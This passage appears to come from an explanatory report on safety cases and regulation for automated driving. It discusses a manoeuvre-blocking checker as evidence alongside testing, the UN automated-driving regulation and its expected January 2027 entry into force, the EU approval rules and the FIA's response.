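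A proof about a checker could support part of such a safety case, but it could not replace the three kinds of testing. Yu and colleagues claim in their safety case that SimLingo can reject dangerous instructions from a user in nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing. Trying many instructions in simulation could provide evidence for this claim. A checker could provide different evidence because, under its stated assumptions, it would block an unsafe manoeuvre whatever the user had asked for.

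The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

The regulation under the 1958 agreement, provisionally numbered 185, was not in force as of October 2026. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. However, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and member countries have six months from the notification to object. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

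The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under a 2026 amendment, approval authorities or their technical services assess these systems against detailed EU specifications. Automated valet parking has a separate set of specifications.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules. It cautioned that they are the start of an evolving framework and do not definitively validate automated driving systems.
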